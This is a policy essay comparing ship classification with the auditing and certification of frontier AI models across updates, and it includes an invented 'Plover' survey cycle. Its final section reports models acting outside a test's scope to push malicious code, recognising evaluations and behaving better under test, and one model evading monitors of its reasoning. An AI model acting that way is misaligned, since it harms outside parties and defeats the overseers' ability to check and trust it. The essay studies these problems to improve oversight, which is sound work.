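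The harder problem is deciding what an accreditor should test. An experienced financial auditor knows how to sample records and stand up to a client, but may not know how to tell whether a model has hidden capabilities. A machine learning researcher may have the opposite strengths. Desai accepts that both kinds of expertise are needed and that neither automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. A mixed team seems the obvious solution, though accreditation bodies would still need a way to judge it.

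An accreditor could test candidate auditors directly by giving them a practice system with known faults. If it planted ten faults in a model and its records, and one team found nine while another found three, those results would be better evidence of the teams' ability than their qualifications are. The test would be less informative about their ability to find new kinds of fault, since the accreditor can only plant faults it has already thought of.

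AI companies pay their auditors, just as shipowners pay the societies that class their ships, and even a skilled auditor may hesitate to displease a client. Desai says an auditor's independence is really tested when it finds something the developer would rather not hear. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of independent directors, which is better than reporting to the managers whose work it examined, but the company can still choose a different auditor the following year.

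### Other ways to arrange outside examination

Each of the main alternatives would fill some of the accord's gaps.

| Design | Who examines | What a company risks by failing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor the company chooses | Embarrassment | Signed; auditors due by 31 December |
| Graded assurance levels | Private auditors with access to confidential information | A bad report or a low grade | Proposal |
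| California's Senate Bill 813 (2025 version) | Private bodies that the state approves | A certificate that helps in court | Did not pass in 2025 |
| AIUC-1 | Assessors who test AI agents | A certificate that customers and insurers may want | Available to companies |
| FRONTIER Act | A federal regulator | A ban on a dangerous model | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator | Permission to release | Not law |
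| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | A ban, and liability for harm | Discussion draft |

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, wants to grade audits by how much confidence they justify. The lowest of its four levels is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. AVERI wants private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, to have deep and secure access to nonpublic information.

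Grades would make it much easier to distinguish consultants who spent two weeks reading policies from specialists who spent six months testing models. The companies could adopt grades under the accord without a new law by publishing the level of each audit. At the highest level, the auditor stays permanently, so nobody has to decide which updates to a changing system require the auditor to return. METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn fell well short of that level because Anthropic could refuse its requests.

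Customers could easily misread the grades, however. A grade describes how thoroughly the auditor examined the company, and a thorough audit may find more faults than a superficial one. A company with a high grade and six known problems could be safer than a competitor with a low grade and no known problems. Grades below the highest level can also go out of date, like any certificate.

An early version of California's Senate Bill 813, from 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer sued for injury or property damage could then have used its certificate as a defence. The attraction is that the state could supervise the certifiers instead of hiring enough specialists to examine every model.

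The legal defence would give developers a strong reason to get certified, but it would make the treatment of updates much more important. Suppose a body certifies a chatbot in March, the developer retrains it in April, and the new version gives a user dangerous medical advice in May. The developer would argue that the certificate still applied, while the injured user would say it covered only the March version. Unless the certificate stated which changes invalidated it, a judge would have to decide after the harm had happened. A developer might also prefer whichever approved body had the most lenient rules on updates. The state could withdraw its approval from lenient bodies, but only if it noticed the problem in time.

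### Insurance and repeated testing

Insurers paid for the first ship registers because they lost money when a bad ship sank. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is applying similar reasoning to AI agents and has developed a standard for them, AIUC-1. Desai reports that AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now offer AIUC-1 certification together with a SOC 2 examination, an established audit of how a company protects its customers' data. The package includes technical tests of the agents, which assessors repeat every quarter.

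Testing four times a year suits faults that last but is of little use against short-lived ones. If an update makes a customer-service agent reveal private data and nobody notices, the next quarterly test could catch the fault within three months, and within about six weeks on average. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was live for about five days, so a quarterly test on a random date would have had roughly a 5% chance of falling in that period. OpenAI's two launches in September 2026 could both have happened between tests.

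Insurers have a better reason than most auditors to ask about updates, because they may have to pay for the consequences. They could require policyholders to report every change of model, as car insurers ask about engine modifications. They could also charge more to cover an agent if the supplier of its model makes changes without notice.

Shared models make this harder to price. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year (invented figures). It expects to pay about $10 million, and will rarely pay more than $20 million if the claims are unrelated. But if 400 of these companies use the same model and a bad update causes losses at a quarter of them, the insurer owes $100 million at once. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* agrees with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that correlated behaviour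 and dependence on a few suppliers are among the risks of AI. An insurer concerned about these risks would want the shared model tested after an update, as well as each customer's agent.

Insurance is least helpful for the worst harms. If a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether the damage is $50 million or $5 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger loss. Insurance-linked standards are therefore more promising for companies that sell AI agents than for a frontier developer whose model could help someone make a biological weapon.

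### The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The US government has already forced AI models off the market without having a certificate it could suspend. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on 1 July.

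Export controls normally limit which technologies a company may supply to foreign countries and people. They were not designed to check whether a product is safe or to keep that check up to date. But unlike the accord, they give the government a penalty that a company can't ignore.

In the same month, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, because the government had forced out Anthropic's models and persuaded OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6.

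The leading companies agreed to the framework at the White House in early August. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish it. Outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers or what its thresholds are. Keeping some tests secret can be justified, since a developer could otherwise train its model to pass them, but keeping the scope secret is much harder to justify. A small developer that has never attended these meetings can't tell whether its next model needs a review, and no outsider can tell whether an update to a reviewed model needs another review.

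The 30-day period would also be hard to combine with frequent releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September 2026, a week after GPT-6 Sol. To give the government the full 30 days with GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI would have had to hand it over by 30 August, more than three weeks before GPT-6 Sol came out. The government therefore either reviews some updates much faster or leaves some unreviewed.

### Three proposals in Congress

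Members of Congress have proposed three major bills that would give the government explicit authority over frontier models. As of 4 December, none was law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would leave stronger state laws in place, so a developer might still have to meet California's requirements.

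Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. This makes the bill more flexible, but if the regulator blocked a model, its developer could reasonably ask which rule it had broken.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which would work well for dangers that can't be undone after release. Its effect on updates would depend largely on what counts as a new model. If every retrained version needed approval, OpenAI would have had to apply for each of the five major updates it made to GPT-4o in a year, and the regulator would need enough staff to answer promptly. If only a new product name counted, developers could avoid review by making large changes to a model without renaming it.

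The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could learn about an update while the developer was still preparing it and hear doubts from staff who had tried it. In April 2025, for example, an evaluator at OpenAI might have heard testers say that the updated GPT-4o felt slightly off. METR's staff had similar access at Anthropic, but at the company's invitation.

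People who work beside a company's staff for years can start to see things the company's way. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector may be stationed at one nuclear power plant. AI evaluators would face a further temptation, because the companies they watched could offer them far higher salaries than the government pays.

The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability would give developers a reason to test every update properly, even those too small to prompt an outside evaluation, because they would have to pay for the damage whatever the size of the update. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which none of the private auditing schemes could do.

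None of this will happen soon. Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and Duball says Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said that technological progress has made an earlier House task force's recommendations obsolete, and the same could happen to any detailed law passed now. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin around July 2028. Until then, the companies' auditors would have only the powers that the companies chose to give them.

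## What carries over from ships to frontier models, and what does not

Six AI companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, but these auditors will have few of a ship surveyor's powers. A surveyor comes aboard every year, can set a deadline for a repair, and works for a society that can suspend the ship's class. Other regimes have some of these powers, but rarely all.

| | Ship classification | FDA change plan | UN Regulation 156 (cars) | EU AI Act certificate | METR's reviews of Anthropic | White House accord |
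|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the examiner approves | The ship | A device and its planned changes | The maker's update procedures | One high-risk AI system | Nothing; METR comments on risk reports and research | Nothing; an auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Scheduled examination | Yearly, and in depth every five years | None for the plan | At least every three years | Renewal within four or five years; audits at no set interval | None fixed | None fixed |
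| Triggers | Damage, repairs, alterations | A change outside the plan | An update that affects type approval | A change that could affect compliance or purpose | A heavily redacted report on a model past the research threshold | None |
| Dated conditions | Yes | None in the plan | None specific to updates | Yes | No | No |
| Suspension | Yes; automatic after a missed survey | FDA can seek to have the device seized | The authority can withdraw the certificate | Yes | No | No |
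| Who pays | The shipowner | The maker, through fees, and taxpayers | The maker | The provider | METR takes no payment | The AI company |
| Who checks the examiner | Flag states, outside auditors, the European Commission | Congress and the courts | National governments | The national authority that designated it | Nobody formally | Nobody yet |
| What the holder can lose | Class, statutory certificates and often insurance | The right to make planned changes without applying | Approval for new models | The right to sell the system in the EU | Reputation | Reputation |

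The EU certificate comes closest to ship classification, but it doesn't cover general-purpose models.

The bottom row would be the hardest to copy. Losing class hurts a shipowner because flag states and insurers rely on class, and an AI auditor can't create that reliance alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments require audits of the AI they buy and clarify when AI companies need insurance for AI risks. Either step would give a developer something to lose if it failed an audit.

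The same paper draws lessons for AI from food safety, consumer products, safety-critical engineering, aviation, penetration testing and financial auditing. It does not cover shipping, but several of its proposals resemble shipping practice, such as certification that lapses on a material change and a body that audits the auditors. The aviation case illustrates the risk of delegation. Before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, Boeing itself had come to certify 96% of the aircraft's parts, and 39% of the employees who acted for the regulator reported "undue pressure" from managers. An AI developer's staff would be in a similar position if they alone decided which updates were material.

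AI auditors could depend on their clients more than classification societies do. A large classification society has thousands of ships, while an auditor that worked only for the accord's six signatories, in equal shares, would get 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once that client supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. They suggest that auditors could also take other kinds of work, and call for progress by the end of 2026 on payment models that don't depend on the audited company.

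### Why a calendar alone is not enough

If material changes occur randomly and independently, at an average rate of r a year, the chance that none has occurred t years after an examination is exp(−rt). We can derive this by dividing the period into n short steps, each with a probability rt/n of a change. The chance of no change in any step is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rt) as n grows.

All the figures in this example are invented. A ship that undergoes one unreported material change every 20 years has an r of 0.05. A frontier model with 24 updates a year, one in twenty of them material, has an r of 1.2. The last column below assumes that a trigger catches four in five of the model's material updates and that somebody examines them before release, which reduces r to 0.24.

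| Time since the last examination | Ship | Model, calendar only | Model, calendar and triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 99.6% | 90% | 98% |
| 3 months | 99% | 74% | 94% |
| 6 months | 98% | 55% | 89% |
| 1 year | 95% | 30% | 79% |
| 5 years | 78% | 0.2% | 30% |

A year after its survey, the ship still has a 95% chance of matching its certificate. With scheduled examinations alone, the model would need one every 15 days to have the same chance, which is as often as the developer updates it. With the trigger as well, an examination every three months is almost enough. The trigger isn't enough by itself either, because the updates it misses build up.

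The results depend heavily on the assumptions. A ship's rate rises with age, and for a tanker with bare steel in its ballast tanks, like the *Erika*, it would be far above 0.05. Nobody has measured what share of AI updates are material. If it were one in five instead of one in twenty, the chance that a model still matches its certificate after a month would fall from 90% to 67%. The formula also ignores small losses that add up even when no single update is material. A certificate that still matches the system provides little assurance if the original examination was poor.

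Twenty-four updates a year is high for one model, but not for one company. OpenAI made seven releases or updates in the eleven weeks between the system cards for GPT-6 Astra, dated 3 September 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), and GPT-6.2, dated 17 November (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026), counting those two models. In between, it launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna, then GPT-6.1 Sol, and updated Sol and Luna on 7 October (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). Later that month it published addenda for GPT-6.1 Terra (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026) and GPT-Rosalind-6 (OpenAI, *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, 2026). Most of these were separate models, but an auditor responsible for the whole company would have had to keep up with all of them.

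The rate also depends on how detailed the certificate is. CDEI found that in cybersecurity, more detailed certifications may expire sooner. If a certificate lists a model's results on 200 tests, many updates will make part of it wrong. A certificate that only confirms that the developer tests each release will stay accurate for longer, but it gives customers less information.

Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing different things at different frequencies. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so an auditor might review them once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would each trigger a review, and software would monitor the API and configuration continuously. This makes more sense than choosing one interval for everything. But they concede there is no consensus on what should trigger a new certification, so nobody yet knows how to build the trigger in the last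 column of the table.

### A survey cycle for a frontier model

The *Plover*, an invented frontier model, shows how a survey cycle could work. Its certificate lasts one year, compared with five for a ship. An outside examiner tests it every three months and keeps a register of every configuration that customers can use. Each entry identifies the weights by a hash and records the system prompt, tools, memory rules, filters and routing. The API returns the matching entry's number with every answer, so customers can check which configuration they are using.

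A register that recorded only model weights would not be enough. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of OpenAI's model that shared the same checkpoint but had different safeguards. An early variant with the separate biological filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, while the model with full production safeguards refused every time.

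The developer sorts each change into one of three classes.

| Class | Examples | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | A corrected spelling mistake in a help page | The developer adds it to the change log |
| Tested | A new system prompt, filter or routing rule | The developer runs agreed tests, and the examiner has two working days to demand a full examination |
| Examined | Any further training, weaker safeguards, tools that reach new systems, an expert tester's unresolved objection | The examiner tests the new configuration |

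If a change's class is unclear, the higher class applies. Each quarter the examiner also traces a random sample of changes through the developer's records to catch any that the developer put in too low a class.

When the examiner finds a fault that is tolerable for a while, it can set a condition with a deadline, as a classification society does. The certificate is suspended automatically if the developer misses a quarterly examination, misses a deadline without first agreeing a postponement, or runs a configuration that isn't on the register. This is stricter than shipping, where someone at the society decides whether to suspend after a missed repair deadline. The stricter rule is reasonable because a developer can usually restore an old version within a day or two, while a shipowner may have to wait months for a dry dock.

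On 1 March 2028 the developer tells the examiner that it has trained version 4.3 of the *Plover* on users' ratings. Any further training requires an examination, so the developer sends a list of the safety claims that the update might affect. The examiner remembers GPT-4o and adds flattery, which the developer had left out, then has several people talk to the new version for two days without a script. They find nothing unusual.

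The examiner also sends 3,000 dangerous biology requests to each version. With its filters on, version 4.3 refuses them all, so its failure rate on requests of that kind is probably below 0.1%. With the filters off, it refuses only 91%, down from 99% for version 4.2. The update has weakened one of two layers of protection without any visible effect on customers.

On 14 March the examiner allows the release, on condition that the developer restores the model's own refusal rate to at least 98% by 30 April. Until then, the developer may not weaken the filters or sell access without them. If version 4.3 had failed the test with its filters on, the examiner would have refused the release, just as a classification society won't let a ship sail with a crack that threatens its strength.

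The developer submits version 4.4 on 10 April. The repair involved more training, so it needs its own examination, including a new check for flattery. Without filters, the new version refuses 98.6% of the requests, and the examiner clears the condition on 22 April. If the developer had done nothing, the certificate would have been suspended on 1 May, and customers who needed a certified model would have had to go back to version 4.2.

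Part of this has already happened. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent preliminary findings four days later. After it reported the missing refusals, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request in the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. This is encouraging, but the work took 18 days and covered only biology. If every update took that long to examine, the next would always arrive before the examiner had finished, so the cycle depends on keeping most changes out of the highest class.

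Urgent repairs need an exception. If somebody publishes a jailbreak, a two-week examination would leave the *Plover* exposed even though a fix was ready. The developer could install a tighter filter immediately and have it examined within a week. The exception shouldn't cover retraining, because new weights may bring faults that are harder to spot than the one they repair.

### Wear and new abilities

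Ships mostly deteriorate in ways that surveyors know, such as corrosion and cracking in familiar places, and an old hull never acquires an ability that its builder didn't intend. But a retrained model can become better at writing malicious software even if the developer only wanted it to write better spreadsheets, and checking only for known faults will not reveal this.

In *Who Rules the Future?*, the marine engineer Fuhrmann (2026) makes the related objection that traditional class rules were built for deterministic systems, which engineers can test against known criteria, whereas AI makes decisions probabilistically. This difference is real, but testing for an ability that nobody has thought of is a much harder problem. Corrosion is uncertain too, and an examiner can estimate a failure rate by running enough tests.

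The best reply is that ships sometimes change in kind too. After a conversion, a classification society checks for more than wear. An examiner could likewise treat a large gain in a model's abilities as a conversion and reopen the whole safety case. The examiner would also need time for open-ended testing, as penetration testers have when they look for ways into a company's network.

Classification societies are adapting to software that makes decisions. Fuhrmann reports that ABS has classed an unmanned ocean-going craft made by Saildrone, and that ABS tests control systems in simulation before a vessel goes to sea. But a navigation system does only one job, so a surveyor can at least list the kinds of encounter it must handle, which nobody can do for a general-purpose model.

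### Rules without long experience

Surveyors use tables of how much steel a ship is allowed to lose to rust, which are based on experience with many thousands of hulls and a good many wrecks. AI has no equivalent, and Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI that are detailed enough to use. Experience with AI may also go out of date faster, since developers replace models within months, while a ship can trade for 25 years.

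But classification began without good rules. For about seventy years, between the earliest surviving register and the rules of 1834, grades relied largely on surveyors' judgment. AI examiners could likewise start by publishing reasoned opinions and turn them into rules as they learn which warnings matter.

They could also learn faster than the societies did. An examiner can run the same test on an old and a new model a thousand times, whereas a surveyor can't sink the *Linnet* repeatedly to find its weakest frame. Developers could share faults found in each other's models, as CPEM wanted the societies to do with sister ships. The reply fails for the most serious dangers, because nobody should wait for a few catastrophes before writing the rules. Examiners will have to learn about those dangers from near misses and set limits well before they can justify the exact numbers.

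### One version, millions of users

If a surveyor misses a crack, one ship may sink. Even the *Erika*'s sister ships had different owners, cargoes and repairs, whereas a developer can give the same faulty model to hundreds of millions of people in a day.

Every copy of a model version is identical, so one examination covers them all. This is a strong argument for examining models more thoroughly than ships, and it also makes thorough examination affordable. For a version with 500 million users, a $2 million examination would cost less than half a cent per user, and no shipowner can spread the cost of a survey that widely.

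A gradual release would limit the damage from faults that the examiner missed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that tests before deployment are necessary but can't be the "center of gravity" for control. It notes that the most worrying behaviour of Anthropic's Mythos Preview emerged only when staff used the model under monitoring. It therefore recommends that developers deploy in stages, monitor models in use and have them authorised repeatedly. This approach suits the *Plover*'s cycle, except for dangers where even one early user could do irreparable harm.

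Scale also makes suspension harder. Taking one ship out of service inconveniences its customers, but suspending a model that thousands of hospitals and banks depend on could cause more harm than the fault itself. The developer would therefore have reason to doubt the examiner's threat to suspend it. Keeping the previous certified version ready to run would make the threat much more believable. A shipowner can't switch back to an earlier version of a ship, so the arrangement could work better for models in this respect.

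### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a ship's hull, an AI model may behave differently when it is being inspected. The evidence from 2026 makes this the most serious limit of the analogy.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), nobody was harmed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs.

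Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, then tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. However, the newer Claude models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as intended), which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore could not confidently conclude that the newer models were better aligned. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement.

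Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fake, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It might have been more careful if it had thought the targets were real. AISI left this model out of some comparisons because it couldn't trust the results.

An examiner also cannot simply ask a model what it would do. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation, six of seven models frequently went ahead with the attack in circumstances where they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people.

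OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the same problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that its system card reports more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra showed, with about the same scores on most alignment tests. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had already concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. OpenAI made a similar concession when it revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

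Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will misbehave in only about 0.5% of tests, and running 300,000 tests instead of 300 will just give a more precise estimate of that misleading figure.

One reply is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose results none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. But UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, an update on recent models, reports that all of them could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use when prompted. Better test design is worth pursuing, but a certifier shouldn't assume that it will keep models from recognising tests.

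Another is to watch the model in real use, where there is no test for it to recognise. The examiner could read a random sample of real conversations, much as port inspectors turn up on a day the owner didn't choose. This works best for common faults, and it gets harder if models become less transparent. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning.

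Shipping has some experience of this problem because crews, unlike hulls, can recognise a survey. The *Dali*'s crew could have hidden its misuse of the flushing pump for a day. A surveyor can get around this by relying on things the crew can't rearrange for a visit, such as a pump that restarts automatically after a power cut. The equivalent for AI is a control that works however the model behaves, like the server that blocked excessive refunds. An examiner can test such a control without hiding the test from the model.

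Surveyors also know to record any part of a ship they could not examine. When the *Erika*'s tanks were full, an honest report would say that nobody had inspected them. Similarly, if a model behaves well in a test that it has probably recognised as a test, the examiner should record the claim that it behaves well as unexamined. The developer could still release the model if other safeguards were strong enough, but the certificate should make clear to customers that it depends on those safeguards.
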